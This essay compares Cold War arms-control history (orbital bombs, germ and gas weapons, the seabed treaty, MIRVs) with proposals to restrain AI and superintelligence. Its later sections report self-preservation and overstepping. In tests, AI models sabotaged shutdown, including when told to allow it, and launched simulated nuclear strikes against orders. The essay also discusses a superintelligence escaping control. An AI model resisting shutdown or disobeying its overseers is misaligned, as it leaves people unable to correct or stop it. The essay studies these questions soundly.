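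The timing of the Cuban missile crisis fits Moscow's decision better than Washington's. Andrei Gromyko rejected the proposal on 17 October, five days before Kennedy made the crisis public, and accepted it eleven months later. Buono thinks the narrow escape made arms control in general more urgent. He also cites a State Department paper on what to negotiate with Moscow after Cuba, which revived the proposal and went to the group of advisers who had managed the crisis. But the paper shows only that Americans returned to something they had already approved, not why the Soviet government changed its mind.

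In those eleven months, Moscow had also gained more useful spy satellites of its own, Washington had stopped insisting on inspection, and the two sides had signed the test ban. Buono traces the test ban partly to the Cuban missile crisis, which may therefore have helped indirectly by making Moscow more willing to sign agreements. That seems likely, but this evidence cannot establish whether Moscow would have refused again without the crisis.

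The scare also had the opposite effect on some people. American military officials wanted "technological insurance" against Soviet weapons in space, and Kennedy's space committee spent the following spring planning how to respond if Soviet bombs appeared in orbit. In August 1963, the month of the test ban, Kennedy gave Program 437 top priority. Moscow kept developing its fractional orbital missiles. After a near miss, both governments know that war is possible, but they may respond by preparing for it instead of disarming.

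### Dead sheep and a leaking bomb

In March 1968 a jet was spraying the nerve agent VX over the army's Dugway Proving Ground in Utah when some escaped at too high an altitude. The wind carried it into nearby valleys, where it killed or crippled about 6,000 sheep. On 8 July 1969 sarin leaked from a bomb at an American depot on Okinawa, the Japanese island that the United States then governed, and 23 soldiers and a civilian needed treatment. Many Okinawans first learned that there was nerve gas on their island when the press reported the leak ten days later.

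These accidents mattered to the officials who reviewed American policy. When the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group listed the causes of the controversy at the time, it began with "a series of incidents" in testing, transport, disposal and overseas storage. The use of tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam came later in the list.

The Okinawa leak came too late to start the review. Melvin Laird had asked for one on 30 April, citing the country's "public posture" among other reasons, and Kissinger (1969) had ordered it by the end of May in *National Security Study Memorandum 59*. The Dugway incident happened early enough that it could have prompted the review. The leak could still have affected what followed. In August the Senate voted to restrict open-air testing, and that month the government stopped replenishing its biological stocks until the review was over.

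Also, both accidents released nerve gas, which the United States kept. The biological weapons that Nixon gave up had caused no comparable scandal. None of the arguments for and against a lethal biological arsenal that Mauroni reprints from the November paper refers to an accident or past attack.

Officials drew a more limited lesson about nerve gas. They agreed to keep improving safety and planned to remove the 1,600 tons of chemical stocks on Okinawa. They also had hopes for a new kind of shell that would keep two fairly harmless chemicals apart until it was fired. Such a shell would be safer to store and move, and officials expected it to ease their political problems. The accidents helped put all these weapons under review, but they do not explain why Nixon gave up the biological ones.

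### The failure to control the atomic bomb

The lawyers who wanted early rules for space had in mind the failed attempt to control atomic energy. In June 1946 the United States proposed an international authority to control it. Bernard Baruch, who presented the plan, wanted inspections and penalties to be working before the United States gave up its bombs, with no country able to veto the penalties. The Soviet Union wanted a ban on the bombs first and refused to give up its veto. The talks stalled, and in 1949 the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

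Many people concluded that legal limits on the atomic bomb had come too late and that limits should come earlier next time. The arms control agency's warning of a "grim game" in orbit was a prediction, but it was based on nearly two decades of observing an arms race on the ground.

The 1946 talks on controlling the atomic bomb failed because one side had a lead it would not give up without guarantees and the other was determined to catch up. They were hardly late, since they began less than a year after Hiroshima, when only one country had the bomb. The superpowers were in a better position to agree on orbital bombs in 1963 because neither had any to protect. The failure of 1946 therefore does not quite support the lesson people took from it, that restraint comes too late once a weapon has been built. It is not always too late, since Nixon later gave up a biological arsenal that already existed.

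### How much was really foresight

Orbital weapons are the best example of restraint that came before the danger had been experienced. No country is known to have put a warhead in orbit, and American officials already doubted the idea in 1949 and 1955, before Sputnik, Starfish Prime or the missile crisis. But they mostly foresaw a bad weapon and an expensive race, not a catastrophe. A government can act on that kind of forecast more easily, because it only has to decline to spend money.

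In Antarctica, the ban on nuclear explosions addressed a harm already known from elsewhere. Only the ban on military bases addressed a danger that had not yet occurred, and countries gave up little by accepting it. Biological weapons are harder to classify. Matthew Meselson showed foresight in warning about cheap weapons spreading to other countries, though it is unclear how much his warning influenced Nixon. The officials around Nixon wrongly believed that nobody had used biological weapons.

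Smaller harms can partly stand in for a catastrophe. They made governments pay attention and gave outsiders such as the Argentine delegation an argument that was hard to dismiss. But the resulting limits usually covered little more than whatever had caused the alarm. The 1963 test ban stopped the explosions that spread fallout and damaged satellites, but let both sides keep testing underground. After the nerve gas accidents, Congress restricted open-air trials. The Geneva Protocol is the main exception, because it extended the reaction against gas to germs, but it banned only their use, and the United States and the Soviet Union both went on to build biological weapons. If AI follows this pattern, the public alarm of 2026 could produce rules against particular failures fairly easily. None of these earlier scares led states to give up a capability they still wanted, so getting them to do that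 with AI would take something more.

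## Weapons the same states kept in the same years

The superpowers kept their nerve gas, built anti-satellite weapons and learned to put several warheads on one missile in the same decade that they banned orbital bombs and biological weapons. Studying only the bans could mislead, because the features they shared, such as worried scientists and pressure from smaller countries, may have been just as common where no ban followed. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that the failures to reach agreement most need explaining, because states usually arm without any agreed limits.

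A fairer test compares a weapon that states gave up with a closely related one they kept. The same governments made both decisions in roughly the same political climate, so Colin Gray's point about hostile relations cannot explain why they gave up one weapon and kept the other.

### Military value and the problem of inspection

Lamberth and Scharre, in *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence*, think states want to limit a weapon when its horror outweighs its military value. By horror they mean that it is cruel, kills indiscriminately or makes war more likely. Whether states can agree on a limit depends on how clear the rule is, whether armed forces can obey it, whether others can check that they do, and how many countries must join. Most states have renounced gas, but the nuclear powers keep their bombs, even though nuclear weapons are far more horrible. Lamberth and Scharre conclude that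 arms control works most often for weapons "that are not especially valuable". They add that a weapon may be easier to ban before armed forces depend on it.

Coe and Vaynman put more weight on monitoring. In their model, one state promises not to arm, and its rival rewards it for as long as it seems to comply. If the rival relies only on its own spies and satellites, a deal is possible when

$$\delta\,[\lambda + \tau(1-\lambda)]\,S \;\ge\; -k + \delta\lambda\,(W - V)$$

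The left side is a cheat's expected loss, and the right side is its expected gain. *S* is what both sides save by avoiding an arms race, λ is the chance that a round of secret work produces the weapon, and τ is the chance that the rival detects work that has not yet succeeded. *k* is the cost of the work, and *W* − *V* is how much better off the cheat would be with the weapon than if the deal collapsed. δ discounts the future.

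Suppose, for illustration, that *S* is 10, λ is 0.1, *k* is 1 and *W* − *V* is 50. Ignoring the discount, the rival needs at least a one in three chance of catching the cheat. If the weapon is worth more, so that *W* − *V* is 90, the rival needs a chance of nearly 80 percent.

Inspectors can make arming easier to detect, but they may also learn things that would help their own side in a war. A deal fails when one side needs more openness than the other can safely allow. Coe and Vaynman show that a deal would always be possible, however tempting the weapon, if inspectors could learn nothing except whether the state was arming. They argue that talks on freezing missile numbers failed in 1964 but similar talks succeeded in 1972 because satellites had improved in between.

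The model leaves out weapons that a state would not build anyway, since states don't need a deal to prevent those. Sceptics say orbital bombs were that kind of weapon. The model is therefore more useful for explaining the weapons that states kept.

### Nerve gas and germs

Chemical and biological weapons went through the same American review in 1969 and came before the same committee in Geneva, and few people expected them to be treated differently. In March that year Gerard Smith, the new head of the arms control agency, surveyed the coming talks for Henry Kissinger in *Memorandum From the Director of the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (Smith)*. He wrote that neither kind of weapon needed a new policy yet. Eight months later, Nixon renounced biological weapons but not chemical ones.

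The biggest difference between chemical and biological weapons was their usefulness on the battlefield. Both were officially kept mainly for retaliation, and germs acted too slowly to be much use for that. Nerve gas can kill within minutes, and armies had decades of experience with chemical weapons. Lamberth and Scharre note that Britain, France and the Soviet Union accepted the Geneva Protocol on condition that it would stop binding them if another country broke it. A government that reads the Protocol this way has a reason to keep gas in stock.

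Chemical weapons also had stronger defenders. The Joint Chiefs cared less about biological weapons, and Laird wanted to give those up partly to keep chemical ones. A broad chemical ban might have interfered with the war in Vietnam, where American troops were using tear gas and herbicides but nobody was using biological weapons.

Horror does not explain why states gave up biological weapons before chemical ones. People remembered gas from the First World War, while Nixon's advisers believed that nobody had used germs in modern times, so horror should have led states to give up gas first.

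Verification does not explain the difference either. A pesticide factory can hide nerve gas production much as a vaccine plant can hide anthrax. Yet the superpowers accepted a ban without inspections on biological weapons, which they thought had little value, while a comparable ban on chemical weapons came only with the 1993 convention, which has inspectors. Coe and Vaynman's reasoning would have counted against the ban without inspections, since a state that secretly makes a banned weapon has little fear of being caught if the weapon is easy to hide, and the Soviet Union did cheat.

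The 1972 convention committed its members to keep negotiating about chemical weapons, and those negotiations took another two decades. By 1993 the Cold War was over and large stocks of gas had lost much of their purpose. The delay fits the view that states give up weapons once they no longer want them.

### Bombs in orbit and weapons against satellites

The Outer Space Treaty left both superpowers free to develop weapons for attacking satellites, and both did. The American Program 437 used nuclear-armed missiles based on Johnston Island in the Pacific. In 1968 the Soviet Union began testing a satellite that would steer close to its target and explode. It carried no nuclear weapon, so the treaty allowed it in orbit.

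A bomb in orbit would have done a job that missiles already did better, but no other weapon could replace an anti-satellite weapon, which became more useful as each side came to rely on satellites. It also gave the United States a defense if the ban failed and the Soviets put bombs in orbit.

If Washington had been giving up weapons to protect its spy satellites, a ban on attacking satellites would have been a more obvious request than a ban on bombs in orbit. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed on no ban on attacking satellites in the 1960s. Their 1972 missile agreements forbade interference with the satellites that checked compliance, but let both sides keep anti-satellite weapons. A full ban on these weapons would have been hard to verify, because a missile aimed at a satellite can look like any other missile.

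The superpowers may have treated orbital bombs and anti-satellite weapons more alike in practice than in their treaties. Lamberth and Scharre cite anti-satellite weapons as a case of tacit restraint, in which the superpowers, without any formal agreement, held back from deploying a weapon. Each side had satellites to lose and could expect the other to reply in kind.

### What Washington was protecting on the seabed

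In August 1967 Arvid Pardo, Malta's ambassador to the United Nations, proposed reserving the ocean floor for peaceful purposes. The General Assembly set up a committee, and both superpowers soon needed a position.

William Foster, then head of the arms control agency, wanted to ban nuclear weapons fixed to the seabed more than 12 miles from shore. He told a meeting of President Johnson's senior advisers on 14 May 1968 that it was usually much easier to keep weapons out of a place than to remove them, according to the Office of the Historian's *Record of Meeting of the Committee of Principals*. Paul Nitze of the Defense Department replied that the Soviet Union had more land and the United States had better access to the sea, so the seabed was a better place for American weapons than for Soviet ones.

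Wheeler listed the ideas the Pentagon was considering, including missile tunnels and a vehicle that would crawl along the seabed. None was in the Pentagon's five-year program. Donald Hornig, Johnson's science adviser, did not think the deep ocean was an attractive place for such weapons. Another official said that only one small experimental submarine could reach 4,000 feet by 1969, and that it had cost $60 million.

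At the same meeting, Secretary of State Rusk asked whether the Soviets knew about SOSUS, a network of underwater microphones that tracked submarines, and they did. Washington would accept only a nuclear ban because of these microphones and other American equipment on the ocean floor.

On 18 March 1969 the Soviet Union proposed to demilitarize the seabed beyond 12 miles from shore and open all installations there to reciprocal inspection. The United States submitted a draft in May that banned only nuclear and other mass-destruction weapons, starting three miles from shore. According to FAS's *Seabed Arms Control Treaty*, the Soviet version would have outlawed surveillance systems fixed to the ocean floor, which the United States regarded as essential to its defense. American negotiators argued that nobody could verify complete demilitarization. According to Musto, they also argued that a nuclear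 ban would deal with the greatest threat.

The Joint Chiefs were blunter in private comments attached to a memo by a Pentagon official, Ware (1969), *Memorandum From the Principal Deputy Assistant Secretary of Defense*. They argued that the United States had "more military and commercial installations on the seabed than any other nation", while the Soviets had little or nothing to inspect. Without an inspection clause, Washington could more easily avoid pressure to reveal where its equipment was and what it did. Ware admitted that this reversed the Pentagon's long-held view that every arms control agreement should provide for inspection, but he attributed the change to the difficulty of inspecting anything on the ocean floor.

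Washington was in an unusual position. *Memorandum From Spurgeon Keeny and Morton Halperin* told Kissinger that the key issue was whether the United States wanted to ask for less inspection than the Russians would accept. Coe and Vaynman's theory explains this well. Moscow usually resisted inspectors because it had more secrets to lose, but on the seabed the United States had more to lose.

The Chiefs opposed even a ban limited to nuclear weapons because they thought it could cause "grave harm" to future programs, although their own staff expected the president to overrule them. The survey Smith had sent Kissinger in March set out the case for a ban. Washington had no plans to put nuclear weapons on the seabed, which did not seem worth the cost, and it could keep its missile submarines. The ban would also discourage less advanced countries from using crude nuclear devices on the seabed for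 blackmail.

Smith (1969), in a second memorandum with the same title, called the seabed the only item on the Geneva agenda that seemed negotiable. On 19 August Moscow dropped its demand for full demilitarization but still insisted on a 12-mile limit. Smith (1969), in *Talking Points Prepared for Secretary of State Rogers*, urged the administration to accept 12 miles because most allies preferred it. The Pentagon worried that doing so would weaken its position in separate talks about passage through straits. The treaty that opened for signature in February 1971 has a 12-mile limit and bans only nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction. Time's *Hands Beneath the Sea* had already noted that it "would not beach missile-carrying submarines".

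### Several warheads on one missile

A missile with multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles, or MIRVs, carries several warheads and can aim each at a different target. One missile might then destroy several enemy missiles in their silos, which gives each side a stronger reason to fire first, before it loses its own missiles.

Nixon's advisers debated a ban on MIRVs in June 1969, before either side had deployed them. The Office of the Historian's *Minutes of a National Security Council Meeting*, which are rough notes, record Smith asking whether both countries would be better off with these weapons in ten years. Nixon heard him answer that both would be worse off.

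Nixon asked Wheeler whether stopping tests for a year would bother him. "Yes sir, it would," Wheeler replied. He was not yet satisfied with the American MIRVs, and a halt would leave the United States with single warheads. He wanted to be able to hit more targets, and he said one defensive missile could not destroy a whole cluster of warheads. The group discussed only later whether the Soviets could hide their tests, and Wheeler thought they could by using shorter-range missiles. Nixon had said near the start that they must assume the Soviets would cheat, but Wheeler's stated reasons for opposing a halt were mainly about the American weapon.

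The meeting also shows how the security dilemma works. Richard Helms, the CIA director, told Nixon that the Soviet multiple warhead was a first-strike weapon. Laird said the Soviets could not see the American program as a threat to protected targets such as missile silos, yet Wheeler expected good accuracy from the new Minuteman III. Near the end Nixon remarked, "First strike, counterforce can be an asset." (Counterforce means attacking an enemy's weapons rather than its cities.)

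The MIRV program was also an obstacle to a complete ban on nuclear tests. Smith's March survey listed it among the arguments against a ban, because only underground explosions could show whether the new warheads would survive the X-rays from a nearby blast.

The United States deployed its first MIRVs in 1970, and the Soviet Union followed in the middle of the decade. In 1972 the two countries signed a treaty that strictly limited missile defences. This removed one of Wheeler's reasons for wanting MIRVs, but neither country gave them up. *The Purposes of Arms Control* argues that Nixon's negotiators pursued disarmament, stability and advantage together in that treaty. A MIRV ban would have served disarmament and stability, but Wheeler thought the United States would lose an advantage.

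### What decided between them

| Given up or limited | Kept | Use for what was kept | How easily could a rival check a ban? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Chemical weapons | Retaliation; tear gas and herbicides in Vietnam | Badly for both |
| Nuclear weapons in orbit | Anti-satellite weapons | Destroying satellites, including any that carried bombs | Fairly well for a large force in orbit; badly for missiles on the ground |
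| Nuclear weapons on the seabed | Underwater microphones and missile submarines | Tracking Soviet submarines; nuclear retaliation | Fairly well for a large nuclear force; badly for all military equipment |
| Missile defences | MIRVs | Hitting more targets and getting past defences | Well for big radars and launchers; badly for warheads inside a missile |

The view that states gave up only what they did not want fits these comparisons best, but opposition from the armed forces was not enough to save a weapon. The Joint Chiefs opposed the bans on orbital and seabed weapons because they wanted to keep options open, and civilians overruled them on both. They had more success defending MIRVs, which were already in testing. A current use or a well-funded program seems to have protected a weapon. Biological weapons are a partial exception, since they were given up despite having a factory and a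 stockpile, but Wheeler barely defended them.

Trades between the states explain the terms of these agreements better than they explain which weapons were banned. In the seabed treaty, Washington kept its underwater microphones and Moscow got the 12-mile limit it wanted, but neither side gave the other anything in return for keeping nuclear weapons off the seabed.

MIRVs are the hardest case for those who credit foresight for arms restraint. Smith's warning reached the president in time and changed nothing. Outside pressure had more effect on the agenda. Pardo's speech forced the superpowers to take a position, and Smith warned in September 1969 that countries left out of the Geneva committee might challenge its role if it didn't have a success. But those countries also wanted a complete nuclear test ban. An easy agreement can help governments put off a harder one, and Smith wrote in his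 March survey that a seabed treaty could reduce the pressure for a test ban.

*What History Can Teach* (Cameron 2020) argues that the superpowers also used arms control to keep other countries from challenging their joint dominance. The seabed treaty fits this argument because it discouraged smaller countries from laying nuclear mines, while the superpowers kept MIRVs, which only they were building at the time. Gas fits poorly, because the superpowers kept it even though many countries could make it.

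Four comparisons cannot settle much. All four involve the same two governments, the evidence is mostly American, and one compares different kinds of weapon, MIRVs and missile defences. In three of the four, the superpowers kept what was both more useful and harder to check, so either quality could explain the result. Only the comparison of gas and germ weapons separates the two qualities. A ban on either weapon was hard to check, and the superpowers kept gas, which was more useful.

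A later agreement suggests that states sometimes give up useful weapons. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to scrap all their land-based intermediate-range missiles, which they had already deployed. According to Coe and Vaynman, the first round of talks failed because both sides feared what inspectors would see. The second succeeded after the Americans proposed inspecting a single factory, with a sensor that could recognise a banned missile without revealing the design of the others. Relations were also improving, so the inspection proposal may not fully explain the agreement.

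## Whether states want the AI they would have to give up

In 1969 American officials struggled to say what the country needed biological weapons for, but officials today have no such trouble with AI. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) quotes President Trump's claim that "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" It also notes that in 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a program like the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI). AGI means AI that does most intellectual work at least as well as the most capable people.

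If states give up only what they do not want, the prospects for AI restraint depend on what an agreement covers. A ban on all advanced AI looks hopeless because states would have to give up a great deal that they want. They might give up much less under a ban on superintelligence, if nobody could control a superintelligence anyway, and almost nothing under a ban on letting AI launch nuclear weapons. Some of the disagreement about AI restraint comes from people having different bans in mind.

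### The case that AI is too useful to give up

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) argue in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* that it is a mistake to treat AI as a kind of weapon. Arms control works by counting things and capping their number. But a single AI model can do legal work, write fraudulent emails and help with protein design on the same day, without changing anything an inspector could count. States are really competing for the industry behind the models (chips, factories, engineers and electricity), which they also want for ordinary economic reasons. Dodge and Hochberg conclude that Colin Gray's pessimism about arms control applies more strongly to AI than to missiles.

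*The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) compares AI with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons on eight dimensions and finds AI harder to restrain on most of them. Chemical and biological weapons were unreliable and often less effective than conventional ones, so states could give them up with little loss. AI also has two independent sources of demand, companies seeking profit and armed forces seeking security, and either would continue if the other agreed to stop.

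Another difference is that private companies lead the development of AI, whereas governments led the development of nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* makes this point, following an article by Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison. Nixon could close the Pine Bluff plant because the army owned it and had no customers for its products. AI companies have customers and investors who would fight a ban. In the 1960s, a current use or a well-funded program was usually enough to save a weapon from a ban, and AI has both.

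In *Negotiating AI Limits and Biological Weapons*, Lewis (2026) is pessimistic even about a much narrower agreement, one against using AI to make biological weapons. He argues that governments first have to share a sense of danger, as American and Soviet leaders did after the Second World War and the Cuban missile crisis, and agree that the danger needs a joint response. He sees little sign of either. In his view, China thinks it can manage the risks without pausing development and might enter talks mainly to slow the United States down. Every additional participant would make agreement harder.

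Lewis overstates the role of the missile crisis, since the Antarctic Treaty came before it and Kennedy had already approved the proposal to ban orbital weapons. He also writes that biological weapons have been used only in two small attacks, which leaves out Japan's attacks in China. Neither mistake affects his main point that governments have little reason to negotiate about something unless they all fear it.

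*AI Dialogue with China*, from the Washington think tank R Street, uses the Biological Weapons Convention as a warning. It advises the United States to talk to China but sign nothing, because the side that keeps an agreement loses ground to the side that cheats. That warning is exaggerated for the 1972 convention, since the United States lost nothing it needed. It is more serious for AI, because a government that stopped while its rival continued in secret could lose something valuable.

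Dodge and Hochberg want the United States to deny China advanced chips and to develop AI as quickly as possible. This assumes that whoever builds the most powerful AI will be able to use it. But their article reports that models have resisted being shut down, and says AI systems are developing "a mind of their own".

### An AI that its owner could not control

In RUSI's *The Case for Banning Superintelligent AI, Before It's Too Late*, Des Browne, a former British defence secretary, writes that a nuclear weapon is an instrument that cannot improve itself, copy itself or resist being switched off, whereas a superintelligence could do all three. Miotti (2026) makes the same argument in *We Need an International Treaty to Ban Superintelligence* and concludes that no country has an interest in anyone, including itself, building such a system. Miotti runs ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns for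 a ban.

On this view a superintelligence is more like a pathogen, which multiplies, than a missile, which goes roughly where its owner sends it. Lewis himself says that states rarely use biological weapons because they are "just as likely to turn around and infect the attacker". If a superintelligence had the same defect in a more extreme form, self-interest would be reason enough for a government to give it up, even if it did not trust its rivals or care about world opinion. Nixon gave a similar reason in public for renouncing biological weapons, though his advisers cared more about the weapons' lack of military value.

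To illustrate how far self-interest would take a government, suppose a state gains 100 by controlling superintelligence and its rival loses 100. Both lose 1,000 if the superintelligence escapes control, and the chance of that is 10 percent.

| What the two states do | Average result for each |
|---|---|
| Neither builds it | 0 for both |
| Both race, with equal chances of winning | −100 for both |
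| One builds it and the other stands aside | −10 for the builder, −190 for the other |

Both states would do better under a ban than in a race, but a state that is sure its rival will build the AI loses less by building it first. That advantage disappears only when escape is almost certain. The pathogen comparison therefore supports a joint ban much more strongly than one country stopping alone. Nixon could give up biological weapons alone because they offered the United States little even if they worked.

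The example assumes that racing does not affect the chance of escape. Rendall and colleagues think racing would raise it, because competitors would neglect safety. If a state's withdrawal let its rival slow down, cutting the chance of escape from 25 percent to 5 percent, then withdrawing would be better even than winning the race (−145 against −175). To rely on this, a government would have to be very confident that its rival would slow down.

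### What the proposed bans would cover

The best-known proposal is a one-sentence statement that the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, published in October 2025. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and under control, and the public strongly supports it. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) reported the statement on 22 October. The institute's own account, *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), lists among the signatories the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the retired chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff Mike Mullen, and Trump's former adviser Steve Bannon. In an American poll that the institute released with the statement, 64 percent said that nobody should develop superintelligence until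 scientists agree it is safe and controllable.

A month later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, another nonprofit, published the draft treaty *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*. The United States and China would lead a coalition that limits training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The draft forbids training runs above $10^{24}$ operations and requires approval and monitoring for runs above $10^{22}$. It also restricts research that would bring superintelligence closer. The ban could last for decades.

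The upper limit is below the amount of compute used to train some existing models. The Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 took about $4 \times 10^{24}$ operations to train, and an open model from the American company OpenAI took about $5 \times 10^{24}$. People could keep using existing models, but companies could not train new ones on that scale. The drafters chose a low limit because nobody knows how much training would produce a dangerous model, and because training methods improve every year, so the same compute produces more capable models. They openly accept that the treaty would mean forgoing useful AI, imposing costs on industry and giving up the American lead.

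The draft would therefore require states to give up much more than the argument for it implies. States might have no interest in an AI they cannot control, but the draft would also require them to give up many models they probably could control. The Biological Weapons Convention avoided a similar problem by allowing any germ kept for a peaceful purpose. The draft sets its limit by size instead, which is easier to check but forbids more legitimate work.

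States have banned things that did not yet exist. No country is known to have had a warhead in orbit when the superpowers banned them. *The Misguided Panic About Superintelligence*, Persuasion's reply to Miotti, nevertheless objects that "you can't ban something that doesn't exist." The better objection is that it is hard to describe something that doesn't exist accurately enough to ban it. The 1899 declaration against gas shells, for example, did not cover gas released from cylinders.

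Yang (2026), in *US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile*, uses the pathogen comparison differently, to describe how AI spreads. Nuclear arsenals belong to a few states and stay in known places, while AI models pass quickly among companies and countries. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers can use many models, Chinese models went from a small minority of traffic in February 2026 to a majority in September. This is a good argument for monitoring AI more the way health agencies monitor disease. But the models spread because people find them useful, so their spread does not suggest that states would want to give AI up.

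Even if the comparison between AI and pathogens holds, it would not guarantee restraint. Soviet generals had largely lost interest in biological weapons when Yuri Ovchinnikov persuaded the leadership that genetic engineering would make them worth having. A company could have the same effect on its government by saying it was close to solving the problem of controlling AI.

### Banning uses and keeping the technology

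The Outer Space Treaty banned nuclear weapons from orbit but allowed satellites. According to Quartz, Verity Harding, then a researcher at the AI company DeepMind, took it as a model for AI. Harding observed that the superpowers had agreed on it at a time at least as dangerous as the present. They kept the text short and limited it to what they could agree on, so that rules were in place before anyone landed on the Moon.

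CNAS's *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control* (2022), a report from a Washington think tank, explains why a rule for AI would have to be selective. Promising to use "no AI" in war would be like promising in the late nineteenth century to use no industry. Nobody could have said whether a civilian railway that carried troops broke that promise. But states did negotiate limits on particular industrial products, such as submarines, exploding bullets and poison gas, and some of those limits lasted. When governments ban a new technology, CNAS advises defining it by its purpose, because technical details soon go out of date.

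The clearest candidate is a rule that people, not machines, decide whether to use nuclear weapons. President Biden and President Xi Jinping both affirmed it in 2024, although Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* notes that this was not a formal agreement. The rule resembles the 1963 declaratory ban on orbital weapons. States would also give up little by accepting it, since few leaders would want to hand that decision to a machine. But Rendall and colleagues think automation could appeal to a weaker nuclear state that was losing ground, and they mention the Soviet "dead hand" system as a precedent for automating a launch.

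Shaw, Herzog and Potter (2026), in *Anticipatory Arms Control for the AI Age*, consider a wider set of uses. By anticipatory arms control they mean restraint that begins before a technology takes a military form or becomes hard to limit, much the same as preventive arms control. In April 2026 their centre brought more than 100 officials, scientists and AI company staff to Pacific Grove, California. The organisers later published seven principles, including that humans must control nuclear weapons and that AI must not enable attacks on nuclear or biological facilities. Shaw and colleagues think most of the danger lies between the extremes of human extinction and a terrorist building a bomb in a cave. For example, AI might help a technically advanced country overcome the last obstacles to building a nuclear weapon, or make a leader believe there was a brief chance to strike.

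Banning certain uses of AI is the approach closest to what states did in the 1960s, and it requires them to give up the least. But CNAS's own history shows that complete bans on a weapon have usually lasted better than rules allowing it for some purposes and not others. Governments tried to limit how submarines and bombers could attack, and the limits collapsed in wartime. The ban on nuclear weapons in orbit worked partly because it was complete within one place. A rule about what AI may do inside a command centre has no such boundary, and other states could not easily check whether a state was following it.

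Zia Khan of the Rockefeller Foundation adds in the Quartz article that few countries had rockets in 1967, while businesses everywhere already use algorithms. He thinks any first set of rules would need a permanent body to revise it.

Rules about use would also do little about the danger that worries Browne and Miotti, which is that an AI might stop obeying the government that runs it. A government can promise not to connect an AI to its missiles, but it can't guarantee that an AI it no longer controls will abide by that promise.

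### What AI is worth today

The American biological program was spending $7 million a year on agents and delivery systems in 1969. In *Artificial Intelligence and Global Security*, Ferguson (2026), a historian at the Hoover Institution, assumes that Alphabet, Microsoft, Amazon and Oracle will invest between $4 trillion and $9 trillion in total over five years. A 10 percent return on $9 trillion would be $900 billion of profit a year, which he estimates would require $2.7 trillion of revenue. He doubts that the companies can earn that much and fears a crash.

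A crash would not necessarily make AI easier to give up. The spending shows what companies expect AI to be worth, and it creates owners, lenders and suppliers who would lose if governments restricted AI. Companies already find it hard to restrain themselves. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *AI Is Changing Biological and Nuclear Risks; Governance Must Change Accordingly* notes that several laboratories added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models could help novices make chemical or biological weapons. But it says the industry has often stopped short of restricting models that make money.

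Armed forces have also begun to depend on AI. The Pentagon said it struck more than 2,000 targets in four days during the American war with Iran in 2026. Officers used Palantir's data system Maven together with Anthropic's model Claude to find targets and plan strikes. Maven had more than 20,000 military users by May 2025. In January 2026, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth announced a strategy to create an "AI-first" force.

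Ferguson thinks press reports almost certainly exaggerate how much AI mattered in Iran. It helped the United States hit many targets quickly, but it didn't provide a good way to respond when Iran closed the Strait of Hormuz with threats, mines and a few drones. Speed also carries risks. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) describes how an American missile destroyed a school in Minab on the first day of the war. Iranian authorities counted 168 dead, more than 110 of them children. The likely cause was a targeting failure, not a fault in the missile.

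AI's value for attacking and defending computers is harder to dispute. In April 2026 Anthropic said that an unreleased model, Mythos Preview, had found thousands of unknown flaws in every major operating system and browser. According to Miotti, General Joshua Rudd, who heads the National Security Agency, said that Mythos broke into almost all of the agency's classified systems "not in weeks, but in hours". A government that has seen this will not want to go without such a model while a rival has one. In 1969, by contrast, nobody at Nixon's meeting could describe a task that only biological weapons could do.

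AI has also become a tool for making better AI. Rendall and colleagues write that coding agents, programs that write and test software with little supervision, are already crucial in AI engineering. They think this may be starting a cycle in which each generation of AI speeds up work on the next. The draft treaty is meant to halt development before AI can fully automate AI research. But that ability may be the most valuable of all to a company in a race, so companies would have to stop just when the rewards were rising fastest.

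These facts weigh heavily against a general ban, and against a superintelligence ban with a limit as low as the draft's. They are weaker evidence about superintelligence itself. Claude is useful to the Pentagon because it mostly does what officers ask, and an AI that did not would have much less military value.

### What developers know about control

Some of the evidence that control over AI is imperfect comes from tests designed to provoke misbehaviour. In May 2025 Palisade Research, which studies dangerous behaviour in AI, set models a task and then began to shut them down. Dodge and Hochberg report that OpenAI's o3 sabotaged the shutdown in 79 of 100 runs, and still sabotaged it in 7 when told to allow it. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control* describes another experiment from 2025, in which twelve models played decision-makers in simulated crises and some launched nuclear strikes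 against a supervisor's orders.

The situations were artificial and the models are now old, so the results are weak evidence of how often a current model would disobey. But they show that a capable model can ignore a clear instruction even when no one trained it to. Developers also only partly understand why. Miotti quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, as saying that people understand perhaps three percent of what happens inside AI models.

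Anthropic's conduct shows that a company can think AI dangerous and still want its own side to have it first. It held Mythos back from general release because of what attackers could do with it, and Goldstein writes in *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* that the company is urging its rivals to pursue arms control for AI. But Ferguson notes that in May 2026 it called on the United States to secure a lead of 12 to 24 months over China.

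Governments have few independent means of judging. Browne calls Britain's AI Security Institute important but points out that it tests companies' models only with the companies' consent. Its American counterpart has a budget of $10 million, which Ferguson says is less than a leading laboratory may pay one senior researcher.

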